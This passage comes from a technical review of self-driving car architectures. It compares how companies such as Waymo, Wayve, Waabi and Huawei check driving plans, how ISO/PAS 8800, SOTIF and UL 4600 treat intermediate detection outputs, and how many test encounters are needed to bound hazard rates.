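NVIDIA and Wayve both sell driving systems to carmakers. Nebot and Berrio Perez list NVIDIA's partnership with Mercedes-Benz among several that plan to offer supervised city driving from 2026. In January 2026, NVIDIA said the system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs two stacks in parallel, an end-to-end model that does the main driving and a classical stack that adds safety guardrails. This could be stronger than a checker that uses the planner's own object boxes, provided that the classical stack has its own perception. Test results from the research versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo may not apply to the software in the Mercedes.

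Wayve has promoted a single network since its founding in 2017. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, wants to supply one foundation model to many manufacturers and fleets, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve's diagram also contains a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of how it works.

A 2024 Wayve post describes an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem whose latent representations Wayve enriches through simulation, and which could take in data from other kinds of sensor. According to Understanding AI, this sounds a little like Waymo's sensor fusion encoder. If "Emergency Reflex" is another name for Wayve's safety subsystem, that subsystem works at least partly from latent features, and an assessor couldn't test it simply by supplying made-up bounding boxes.

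### Waabi, Torc and Aurora

Companies that build self-driving trucks make some of the strongest claims about readable designs. Waabi's *Redefining safety* calls its jointly trained system "fully interpretable" and says the system shows exactly why it made a decision. In 2025, Waabi called it the only verifiable end-to-end AI model with reasoning capabilities that truly generalise. The launch text in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled* describes a modular stack with readable intermediate results. None of these statements specifies what the planner takes as input.

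Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, co-wrote the papers on P3, MP3 and QuAD, planners that score a path using predicted occupancy. If Waabi's trucks use such a planner, the company has a good basis for its claim. But in a talk from her years at Uber, posted in 2026, Urtasun presented what was apparently the Neural Motion Planner as the only interpretable planner to go from raw sensor data to a motion plan. That design is weaker because its boxes have no effect on its path.

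Torc describes its system as learned modules trained together, with fixed rules as guardrails. Its engineers examine each module's intermediate outputs, change one part of the stack if necessary, and then test the whole system in closed loop. The closed-loop test is essential because a module can score better by itself and still worsen the performance of a planner trained on the old version's outputs.

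Aurora has tried both approaches. Its *AI Transparency* reports that the company built, fielded and extensively tested "fully end-to-end, undifferentiated" systems, and used what it learned to structure its current one. It also argues that a transparent system is more efficient to verify. Few companies could compare the two designs on the same vehicles, so Aurora's test results would be more useful to an assessor than its general argument.

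### Chinese carmakers and suppliers

Several Chinese companies adopted driving systems with two learned stages and then moved to one. In April 2024, for example, Huawei presented ADS 3.0, a driving system with one network for detecting obstacles and another for prediction, decisions and planning. It also announced an "instinct safety network". A year later, it introduced ADS 4, in which a single "World Action" model drives the car.

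XPeng made a similar change. In May 2024 it announced a perception network called XNet, a planning network called XPlanner and a language model called XBrain. In November 2025 it presented a model that maps images to actions without an intermediate language step.

Li Auto announced a single driving model in July 2024, along with a slower vision-language model that accompanies it. The driving model combines camera and lidar data into bird's-eye-view (BEV) features. It uses these features to decode moving obstacles, other obstacles and road structure, and to plan the path. As described, this is close to PARA-Drive's layout, so the obstacle boxes it outputs would not directly affect the plan.

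*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (Lan and Hao, 2024) reconstructs the 2023 designs of Momenta and Horizon Robotics, both suppliers to carmakers, from talks, videos and a competition report. Momenta's system built a map from sensor data while driving and used it for planning, and the company promised a fully end-to-end system by 2025. Horizon's planner produced a heatmap of suitable positions, which a separate solver turned into a safe and comfortable path. This design came second in a planning competition. Lan and Hao label parts of both accounts as speculation. Both companies have since announced single-network products.

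These designs change quickly, which is a problem for assessors because evidence about the interface in one release may not apply to the next. Lan and Hao inferred from a 2023 presentation that Tesla's planner used the output of an occupancy network, but by 2025 Elluswamy was describing occupancy as an auxiliary output.

These are the main gaps that an assessor would have to fill:

| Company | Check on the plan, as described | What an assessor would still need |
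|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Separate validation layer with hard limits | How often the layer misses a dangerous plan, and whether it has its own perception |
| Tesla | Two chips with copies of the networks | Whether anything else can stop a wrong action |
| Mobileye | Written safety rules | How often perception gives the rules wrong data |
| NVIDIA | Parallel classical stack | Which stack decides when they disagree |
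| Wayve | "Safety expert sub-system" | What the subsystem reads and whether it can overrule the driving model |
| Waabi | Redundant hardware and software, with minimal-risk manoeuvres after a fault | Whether latent features affect the choice of path |
| Torc | Fixed rules | What passes between the modules |
| Huawei | "Instinct safety network" (2024) | Whether the current version still has it, and what it reads |

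### The reasons companies give

Companies that disagree about architecture largely agree that a narrow interface loses information. In Elluswamy's example, the car waits for chickens that intend to cross the road but reverses and drives around geese that are standing still. The difference may lie in how the birds' legs move, which an engineer would be unlikely to think of including in an interface. While at Uber, Urtasun objected that a planner given only a vehicle's state can't recover from a perception error. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, told Understanding AI that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" that are enough for good driving.

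This is a strong argument against passing only boxes to the planner. It doesn't favour a single network over Waymo's design, which passes latent features and keeps the objects for other purposes. It also doesn't show that a company must give up a readable check.

Debugging is more contested. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida that finding a fault in an end-to-end system becomes "just short of impossible". Elluswamy accepts that modular systems are easier to debug but argues that fixing one problem in them creates another, whereas a large network can train on all the difficult cases at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua worried about the same side effect in single networks. Either side could support its case by publishing how many previously passed scenarios fail after each update, but neither does so in these accounts.

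Readable interfaces also reduce the computing needed for simulation. Describing 100 road users with ten numbers each takes 1,000 numbers per moment, while eight five-megapixel colour images take 120 million. Waymo uses its compact descriptions to run simulations at very large scale, and can generate camera and lidar data from them when needed. But Urtasun warned in the Uber talk that simulating only boxes can make a system look safer than it is, because the test leaves out perception errors. A planner that also takes latent features as input cannot run on boxes alone.

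Labelling costs give companies a reason to build a single network. Koopman told Yoshida that a company can employ fewer people if it no longer has to label objects or write the code between modules. The saving is smaller if the company still wants readable outputs, because it needs labels to train and test them. Waymo now uses automatic labellers for part of this work, which reduces the cost. An assessor would still want humans to check a sample, since a labeller that misses half-hidden pedestrians would train the detector to miss them too, and then score those misses as correct.

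The computer in the car sets another limit. Elluswamy argues that a single network takes a predictable time to run, whereas a branching system may slow down in a complicated scene. Predictable timing is valuable when the car has 0.8 seconds to respond to a pedestrian. The need for it also gives companies a reason to switch off outputs that the planner doesn't use, as PARA-Drive's design allows. Waymo accepts the extra work of a separate validation layer but combines its other specialised models, which it found impossible to maintain at scale.

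### Dependence tests on company vehicles

No company discussed here appears to have published an ablation, intervention or other test of whether a system it has deployed depends on its intermediate outputs. Waymo compared planning with and without rationales in EMMA, a research prototype that its researchers say "faces challenges for real-world deployment". NVIDIA's ablations also used research models.

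The closest example comes from Motional, which tested the concept layer CW-Net on a real car with a safety operator. The car ran an earlier, experimental version of the company's learned planner (Tomov, 2026, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*). Once, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. CW-Net's display indicated a stopped vehicle that wasn't there.

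Removing the cone was a simple and convincing intervention that ruled out the obvious explanation, but it didn't confirm the explanation shown on the display. To confirm that, the researchers would have had to suppress the "stopped vehicle" concept and see whether the car drove on.

In another test, the car detected a cyclist and stopped. CW-Net's display suggested that the learned planner had not responded to the cyclist, and a later analysis found that a safety backup system had applied the brakes. An assessor who judged only by the correct detection and safe stop would have wrongly credited the planner and overlooked how much depended on the backup.

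The safety figures that companies publish describe whole vehicles. Waymo reported in December 2025 that, over more than 100 million driverless miles, its vehicles had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Tesla claims that driving with FSD is twice as safe as driving manually, but humans supervised most of the FSD miles, so it is hard to credit the network alone.

Changes in architecture make even these records harder to interpret. An October article (Waymo, 2024) quoted Anguelov as seeing "an opportunity to build a Waymo Foundation Model", so some of the miles probably predate the current design. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that its old safety data still applied would be suspect.

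## What ISO/PAS 8800, SOTIF and UL 4600 ask of intermediate outputs

A manufacturer that wants to cite a detection head as safety evidence must include it in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Three documents are relevant to that argument. ISO 21448 (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product.

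All three standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. They still matter because, as *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out, product laws typically require developers to follow the state of the art, and standards help define it.

### Subjects, editions and status

The older standard ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. A network that reacts late to a half-hidden pedestrian may have no such fault, because every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), calls this a functional insufficiency. It separates an incomplete specification (nobody required the car to expect hidden people) from inadequate performance (the car doesn't do what the specification requires). The current version is the first edition, from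 June 2022. By July 2026, a revision was at the working-draft stage.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and SOTIF to AI. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish before a full international standard is ready. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the two older standards. It explains that AI has too many uses and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so it concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers a learned checker as well as a learned planner.

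The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a full international standard to follow it, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI technology, leaving the details of machine learning to later parts.

UL, an American standards organisation, first published UL 4600 in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) describe it as a set of best practices that prompts engineers with questions like "Have you considered this?" Both work at Edge Case Research, which helped write UL 4600. The standard lets the manufacturer choose the design but requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for it.

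### Whether a head counts as a component

ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements for AI systems and their components, so an assessor has to decide where one component ends and the next begins. Nolte and colleagues quote its definitions: an AI system is an "item or element that utilises one or more AI models", and an AI model produces inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) adds that an AI component can be a model or a step that processes data before or after the model. ISO 26262 applies to any such step that isn't AI-based, even inside an AI system.

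By these definitions, UniAD as a whole is an AI model. Its occupancy step probably falls under ISO 26262, since engineers wrote the formula and chose every constant in it. The cost formula in P3 is harder to classify because engineers wrote it but its weights were learned in training. These are inferences from the definitions.

The definitions don't settle whether a detection head, which is one part of a trained network, counts as a unit. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex titled "Identification of software units within NN-based systems", where NN means neural network, so its drafters evidently expected some engineers to divide up a network. In an annex to an August 2024 draft, ISO also listed attention maps and "interpretable latent features" among possible development measures. Both annexes are informative, meaning they give guidance but set no requirements. It is reasonable to infer that a manufacturer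 may treat a head as a unit, but the definitions don't require it to.

The testing requirement is more useful for drawing the boundary. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates it as requiring tests of the integrated AI system and of every component that "can be tested stand-alone", with pass and fail criteria for each test. Hawkins, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO group.

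In UniAD, a tester can feed in images and score the boxes, but this tests the image encoder and the detection head together. The planner is even harder to test separately because its inputs are latent vectors, and nobody can say whether the car should brake for a given vector without knowing what it represents. The tester has to produce the vector from images, which means testing most of the network. In P3, a tester can check the planner by itself with a made-up occupancy grid, so the same requirement yields much more evidence about P3 than about UniAD.

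SOTIF depends less on this boundary. Its definition covers insufficiencies in the vehicle's electrical and electronic elements, and poor detection can cause a hazard whether or not the head counts as an element. Its contents list includes a "Sense-Plan-Act model", which fits a modular stack well. An analyst who describes UniAD in those three steps would have to add the direct route from the BEV grid to the planner or miss hazards that arise there.

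For UL 4600, Wagner and Carlan organise evidence by function, attaching safety performance indicators to claims about perception, prediction, planning and control. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, such as a rate of perception failures, and crossing the threshold warns that a claim may be false. UniAD's tracker could supply such a rate even though it isn't a separate program. A head like this is therefore easy to include in the safety case, but including it doesn't establish any connection between the perception indicator and the planning claim.

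### From the vehicle's requirement to the detector's

Hawkins works through ISO/PAS 8800 for a network that finds stop signs. The analysis starts with the vehicle, using ISO 26262 to set how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. The engineers then work out how many video frames the decision-making software needs before it acts, and how far away the car must be to stop comfortably. From this they derive requirements for the detector:

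- It must find stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- It must place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.
- It must keep false detections below a set limit.

Hawkins combines the three into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and requires the detector to meet it in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when something partly covers the sign. Mean average precision is a common detection score that reflects missed objects, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes. Hawkins cautions that engineers using a composite score must understand how its parts combine. The same score could come from a detector that misses signs or from one that puts them in slightly the wrong place, and these errors affect driving differently.

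The car in this example has a modular design. The detector updates a database of objects and the decision-making software uses that database, so the engineers can calculate a target for the detector from a target for the car.

A similar calculation for the pedestrian behind the van might assume that the planner brakes once the detector has found a person in at least three of four frames. At ten frames a second, this uses up to half of the 0.8 seconds available. If the detector finds the person in 95% of frames and its errors are independent, the condition fails for 1.4% of pedestrians:

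1 − (0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.95³ × 0.05) ≈ 0.014

A person who is half hidden in one frame is usually half hidden in the next, so the errors won't be independent. If the detector misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, the condition fails for that 5%. An engineer can measure the actual failure rate, which lies between these figures, and adjust the target.

UniAD has no "three of four frames" rule. Training determines how its planner responds to a person, and the response might not depend on the box. A manufacturer could still adopt the 95% target for UniAD's tracker, but nobody could derive that target from the vehicle's requirement. Meeting it would also put no limit on how often the car brakes late.

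Critics have found this step difficult even for other designs, and end-to-end training makes it harder. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for each component. The paper says this hasn't been done for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. Nolte and colleagues likewise write that ISO/PAS 8800 demands traceability from the vehicle to the AI without giving a specific method.

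### A late reaction to a partly hidden pedestrian

Nolte and colleagues apply SOTIF to a scene almost the same as the van example, with a pedestrian about to step out between two parked vehicles. The hazardous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed that leaves no time to slow down. The functional insufficiency is that the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do, which they trace to a specification that leaves out hidden areas. The triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into a hazard, is a pedestrian in such an area.

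This analysis concerns behaviour, so it applies to both UniAD and a modular stack. It also allows two remedies, slowing down before anyone appears or reacting faster afterwards. A detection score can support only the second, because the person can't be detected while the van hides them completely.

The next step is to write requirements under ISO/PAS 8800. Nolte and colleagues derive the requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. In the style of Hawkins's example, an engineer could also require the detector to find a pedestrian 15 to 40 metres ahead within 0.3 seconds of the person becoming at least 30% visible. These figures are invented, and a real project would derive them from speed and braking distance.

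Hawkins's data requirements show what evidence the engineer would then need. His test conditions cover signs that are 10% and 50% hidden, so a similar test would leave out pedestrians who are 70% hidden. His labellers draw each box around the whole sign, including any hidden part. Under the same rule, labellers would have to guess where a pedestrian's hidden legs are, and their guesses would affect the detector's score. People who didn't develop the detector should collect the verification data, and they may add synthetic images for conditions that are hard to photograph.

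An end-to-end planner also learns from recorded driving, so it needs evidence about that data too. If the human drivers in the recordings rarely slowed beside parked vans, perfect labels for hidden areas wouldn't teach the planner to slow there.

A UL 4600 safety case would bring this evidence together under a claim such as "the car avoids hitting pedestrians who emerge from behind parked vehicles". The assessor's job is to look for reasons why each supporting claim could be false:

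| Supporting claim | Counter-argument | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The detection head finds the pedestrian in time | The test set contains few people who are more than half hidden | Detection times, sorted by visibility, distance and lighting |
| The car brakes because of the detection | The plan responds to the parked van, or to features that the box doesn't express | Interventions that change the detection inside the trained model |
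| Nothing cancels the braking | Ego status or the BEV features outweigh the detection | Tests that vary speed and background while the pedestrian stays the same |
| The car stops soon enough | The simulator's brakes and road surface are unrealistic | Closed-loop tests, confirmed on a track |

In a modular stack, the interface supplies most of the evidence for the second claim. In UniAD, a manufacturer has to prove it. Let D mean that the head detects the pedestrian in time:

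P(late braking) = P(D) × P(late braking | D) + P(not D) × P(late braking | not D)

Suppose the head detects 95% of pedestrians in time, and the car brakes late for 2% of those and 60% of the others, or 4.9% overall. If the plan depends on the detection, a head that detects 99% in time should lower this to about 2.6%. Otherwise, the figure stays at 4.9%.

An assessor can't tell from driving logs whether the planner uses the detection head's output. A pedestrian in dark clothes is hard for both the detection head and the planner to handle, so late braking would be more common after missed detections even if the planner never used a detection. The assessor can find out whether improving the head would make the car safer only by intervening on the trained model.

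The same weakness affects monitoring after launch. Wagner and Carlan class perception failure rates as leading indicators, which may predict danger before any crash. They want engineers to keep comparing such predictions with what happens, and to consider grounding the fleet if a claim proves false. An unused head could pass this comparison for a while because it shares features with the planner. After an update that retrains the planner, the head's failure rate could stay low while the driving got worse.

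### Published arguments for end-to-end systems

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to build an assurance argument for an end-to-end product, Wayve's AV2.0. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method that extends the usual structure of claims, arguments and evidence with "defeaters", explicit counter-arguments that the developer must answer or accept as remaining risk. Six of the seven researchers work at the University of Warwick and one at Wayve.

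The safety argument starts from the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe and replaces it with the more concrete claim that the vehicle meets all its requirements. A side claim states that the requirements are complete and correct. The argument then splits into requirements, testing and monitoring after deployment, which are further divided into 15 stages. Each stage covers people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how well the developer has measured each of them. A full argument would have at least 150 parts.

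The three portions presented in the case study cover requirements documents and training data, the qualifications of the testing staff, and monitoring methods. The evidence includes CVs, audit reports and a dataset quality score. Chen and colleagues use "intermediate" artefacts to refer to project documents and datasets, not to bounding boxes or occupancy grids. None of the three portions relies on the network's intermediate outputs.

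This helps Wayve because the argument doesn't require a single network to have readable parts. But most of the evidence concerns how well people organised the work. A qualified tester and an audited plan make a good test more likely, but they don't show that the car brakes for a half-hidden pedestrian. The worked tables also contain no defeaters, although they are one of the method's main attractions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their mostly qualitative measures are not enough for complex evidence.

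Their structure can include intermediate outputs. An assessor could add an intervention test to the test results and attach the defeater "the plan doesn't depend on this detection". The published case study contains no such test.

By contrast, *UniSTPA* has separate units for perception, prediction and planning, and adds a safety monitor and a safety response to the control loop. This gives the analyst specific places to look for hazards. It is a hazard analysis, not a complete safety case, and its results depend on how faithfully the analyst's diagram matches the network.

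Wagner and Carlan's framework applies to any design. They published the top nine levels of its argument and a fault tree that traces a pedestrian collision back to triggering conditions. An end-to-end developer could use both, but would have to supply the evidence connecting a perception failure to the plan.

Written explanations raise further problems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that ISO/PAS 8800 and SOTIF offer incomplete solutions for large language models in vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human values), and a language model's response time is also a problem. The paper also raises the question of what responsibilities a company has when it deploys a model whose internal characteristics it can't access. A carmaker that buys a planner from a supplier could be in this position. It can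 test the car in scenarios, but it can't change a query or an occupancy grid unless its contract gives it access to the model.

### Rules on logging, explanation and internal evidence

ISO/TS 5083:2025 is a technical specification for the safety of whole automated driving systems. According to *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, a summary of its scope, it covers design, testing and the period after deployment for level 3 systems and for level 4 systems, which need no human fallback within their limits. It exempts systems already in operation or under development when it was published. An annex applies the ideas of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving.

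Chen and colleagues explain that ISO/TS 5083 treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation. They draw four post-launch stages from it: monitoring, incident handling, change management and field updates. Monitoring includes collecting sensor logs and system states, but none of the stages, as they describe them, includes explaining each driving decision or proving that a plan depends on an intermediate output.

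The UN's vehicle regulations are binding in the countries that apply them. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, requires a recorder for time-stamped events, such as activation, a request for the driver to take over, or an emergency manoeuvre. It doesn't require the recorder to store detected objects or occupancy. The approval authority assesses the system's behaviour and also reviews the manufacturer's documents on how the system works and why it is safe.

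The UN's guidelines for a broader regulation on automated driving systems take the same mixed approach, combining audits, simulation, track tests, road tests and reports from vehicles in service. A developer whose model has no readable outputs could take part in all of these. If a manufacturer's argument relies on a detection head, the authority could ask for intervention results during an audit. A manufacturer that has to provide an event record may have no duty to provide an explanation or proof that the model's driving depends on its intermediate outputs.

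Logging requirements can still help an assessor if the log contains what the car computed at the time, not boxes that investigators recreated later. Even a complete log of boxes would leave out the latent features that a planner like UniAD's uses to produce its plan.

Two ISO projects may provide more specific guidance. The later parts of the new AI safety series could define how to treat a head inside a larger network. ISO also began a separate technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, in June 2026, which would be a natural place for a standard dependence test. Until a standard includes one, the assessor has to ask for it and can best justify the request by pointing to the manufacturer's own safety case. If the manufacturer cites detection accuracy there as a reason to believe that the car will brake, it is already assuming that the plan depends on the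 detection.

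## How much whole-system testing the outputs can replace

A manufacturer can test a detection head on recorded images without driving the car, and repeat the test overnight for each new software version. Whole-system tests cost far more, so the manufacturer would like to replace some of them with detection results. How many it can replace depends on where the hazards come from.

### Hazards with and without a detection error

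Let an encounter be one pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and call the detection wrong if the head misses the person or finds them too late for the car to stop. The formula for late braking in the previous section also works for hazardous plans in general:

P(hazard) = P(wrong) × P(hazard | wrong) + P(right) × P(hazard | right)

The detection head's accuracy limits how often hazards occur with wrong detections, but not how often they occur with correct ones. Hazards can't accompany wrong detections more often than wrong detections occur.

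Suppose a model produces 100 hazardous plans in 100,000 encounters. Its pedestrian-detection head misses 1,000 pedestrians, and 50 of the hazardous plans coincide with a miss. Engineers then retrain only the head, and the misses fall to 100. If the planner doesn't use the head's output, the plans don't change, and the car is as dangerous as before. There are still 100 hazardous plans, of which perhaps 5 now coincide with a miss and 95 with a correct box.

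More of a driving model's collisions can involve road users it detected than ones it missed. In the closed-loop tests by Ljungbergh and colleagues, UniAD usually detected the vehicle in its way but, without the occupancy step, usually drove into it. The split between the two kinds of collision depends on what counts as a detection. Xiong and colleagues count a road user as detected if a box with a score of at least 0.2 has its centre within two metres. A collision with a detected road user may therefore still come from a perception error, because the box can be misplaced by more than the width of a car.

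*FlowR2A* (2026) shows one failure of each kind in a planner that samples 60 candidate paths and picks one. In the first scene, the perception encoder missed a vehicle that came into view partway through the manoeuvre, and the chosen path collided with it. In the second, the planner ranked an unsafe path above safe ones that were available.

### The number of failure-free encounters

If each encounter has probability p of a hazard, the chance of n encounters without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which is known as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that hazards occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, a tester needs about 30,000 whole-system encounters without a hazard. If one hazard occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

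Now suppose the manufacturer splits the claim. It shows that detections are wrong in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, and that at most 5% of those encounters lead to a hazard. The first term is then at most 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000. To keep the total below 1 in 10,000, the second term must also stay below 1 in 20,000.

| What the tester has to bound | Limit | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
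| Any hazard, tested on the whole system | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Wrong detections | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Hazards after a wrong detection | 5% | 60 |
| Hazards despite a right detection | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

Testing the last row by driving takes twice as many whole-system encounters as testing the original claim. Better detection can't bring the number below what the original claim needs. Even if the head never failed, the second term would have to stay below 1 in 10,000, and testing that would still take 30,000 encounters.

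The split also lowers overall confidence, because the chance that at least one of three separate 95% bounds is wrong could be as high as 15%. Keeping 95% confidence overall raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.1, and the number of encounters needed from 60,000 to about 82,000.

Each of the 60 encounters in the third row must contain a wrong detection. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about 60,000 encounters. Testers could create misses by deleting boxes, but the pedestrian would still be present in the latent features, which the planner might use. When the detection head misses a pedestrian on its own, those features may be poor too.

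### Bounding the second term without driving

The split reduces the test driving needed only if something else bounds the second term, which a written scoring rule can do. P3 scores paths against predicted occupancy, so engineers can check how its planner responds to a pedestrian at each relevant position and probability in the grid. The remaining risk comes from the check's assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake or how fast a pedestrian can run. Engineers can measure how often those assumptions fail.

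However, a strict rule of this kind makes the first term worse. If the grid is the planner's only source of information about pedestrians, missing one will usually create a hazard, so 5% is no longer plausible. The manufacturer could add an emergency brake with its own sensor, or it could treat every miss as a hazard and bound misses at 1 in 20,000. That bound takes about 60,000 labelled encounters, though these can be recordings. UniAD's BEV features, by contrast, may let it brake for someone its tracker missed, but nobody can bound its second term by analysing a formula.

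Another option is to add a checker that stops hazardous plans. Suppose the planner produces a hazardous plan in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters where the detection is correct, and the checker misses at most 3% of those plans. A hazardous plan then gets past the checker in at most about 1 in 33,000 of these encounters. If the checker uses the model's own boxes, it and the planner fail together mainly when the boxes are wrong, and the first term already covers those encounters. But testers need about 100 hazardous plans to establish the 3% figure, and they have to search difficult scenes to find them.

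Engineers can also count only the detection errors that could change what the car does. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) finds these by inserting a hypothetical object into the planner's input at one location after another and recording where the action changes. The main planner is a simple braking controller. It calculates the deceleration needed to stop before each object that is up to 80 metres ahead and within 1.2 metres of the centre of the car's path. The controller decelerates if the largest of these values reaches 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it reaches 3.5 m/s².

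If a car is travelling at 50 km/h on an empty road, a stationary pedestrian anywhere in that 80-metre strip would change its action. If the car is already decelerating for a distant vehicle, only a pedestrian within about 28 metres would change it. Failing to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres is then harmless for the moment, so the tester needn't count the miss in that frame.

Pham Cong and colleagues also prove that examining only the sensitive locations and the detections behind the current action leads to the same action as examining the whole image at high resolution. The proof applies to this controller and to planners that choose among fixed paths by the worst object on each. It assumes that a cropped image yields the same detections as the full one, and that the crops cover every sensitive location that contains an object.

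On real images, the actions matched in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. A mismatch rate above 1 in 100 is far too high to support a bound of 1 in 20,000, and the full-image detector also makes mistakes. The method is more useful for deciding which errors to count. It also needs a planner that takes objects as input, but UniAD's planner takes latent features.

### Correlations between perception errors and driving

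If detection errors reliably led to bad driving, a detection score could serve as a rough substitute for driving tests. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced PKL, which compares a learned planner's output for the detected objects with its output for the true ones, so an error counts only if it affects the planner. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that PKL scores were only somewhat correlated with mean average precision.

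Planner-aware scores don't necessarily predict driving better than scores based on average precision. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected detectors to PlanT, a planner that takes detected objects as input, and measured the driving in simulation. One planner-aware score, a planner-centric path error, had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but scores based on average precision had stronger correlations. These figures suggest that detection matters to PlanT, but they don't apply to a planner that can ignore the detected objects.

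Recent work on end-to-end models mostly scores the plan instead of the detections. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares results for eight methods on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive:

| Open-loop score | Correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| NAVSIM's combined score | 0.90 |
| Progress | 0.83 |
| At-fault collisions | 0.45 |
| Distance from the human path | −0.36 (not significant) |

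The collision score is the closest of these to a safety claim, but it predicts driving performance much less well than the progress score does. One reason is that most methods score near the maximum, so their collision scores vary little. The correlation of 0.45 is also imprecise because it comes from only eight methods, and it is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.9. *iPad* (2025) reports a negative correlation between open-loop collision scores and closed-loop driving performance across saved versions of one model, possibly because recorded traffic doesn't react to the car.

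Correlations between whole models can also hide what happens in individual frames. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) compared the decisions that resulted from running the same detector at low and higher image resolution. Their braking loss penalises braking too little, braking unnecessarily and changing command. On all 850 nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution changed the loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and increased it in 46.9% of those. In a smaller set, 76% of the frames where the loss increased contained a new false detection that affected the controller.

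Each of four detection measures moved in the opposite direction from the decision in 25% to 33% of the braking frames where both changed. For a learned planner the figure was 50% to 51%, about what chance would produce. Pham Cong and Ho also gave an end-to-end camera planner full-size images instead of ones half as wide and high. When the result changed, it got worse 42.1% of the time. That test changes the input, so it can't show whether the planner depends on a named output.

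These results don't mean that better detection is useless. In two comparisons, swapping one detector for another with nearly equal recall made decisions worse in 45.5% and 52.4% of affected frames, so we should expect some reversals from any change to a detector. The effect on actual driving is also unclear. In 70 closed-loop comparisons, the single-frame result pointed in the same direction as the eight-second safety result 57% of the time (confidence interval 41% to 73%).

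Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do without a planner and calculate how hard the car would have to brake for a missed object. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v and a reaction time t:

required braking = v² / [2 × (R − v × t)]

Assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at about 4.6 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead. If the detection head misses the pedestrian for another half-second, the car must brake at 6.9 m/s², which is close to the limit on a dry road. Converting a detection delay into required braking makes the delay much easier to interpret than an average score does.

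Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of detection errors in two datasets fell below their thresholds for concern. But their calculation uses no map, so it can rate cars off the vehicle's path as critical, and these made up about 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes. They correlated their measures with other measures of urgency, not with driving failures. They recommend the measures for finding cases to investigate, not for certification. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) uses a different score, based on constraints on the predicted box, and checks it against collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

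### Critical tests of four end-to-end models

Behaviour tests can find hazards without settling any of these questions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a method for four modular autopilots and later applied it to four end-to-end models. Each test places the car where it must either wait or go. At a yield sign, for example, another vehicle approaches at the speed limit from distance xₐ, and a stationary vehicle blocks the road at distance x_f beyond the crossing. Going is safe if:

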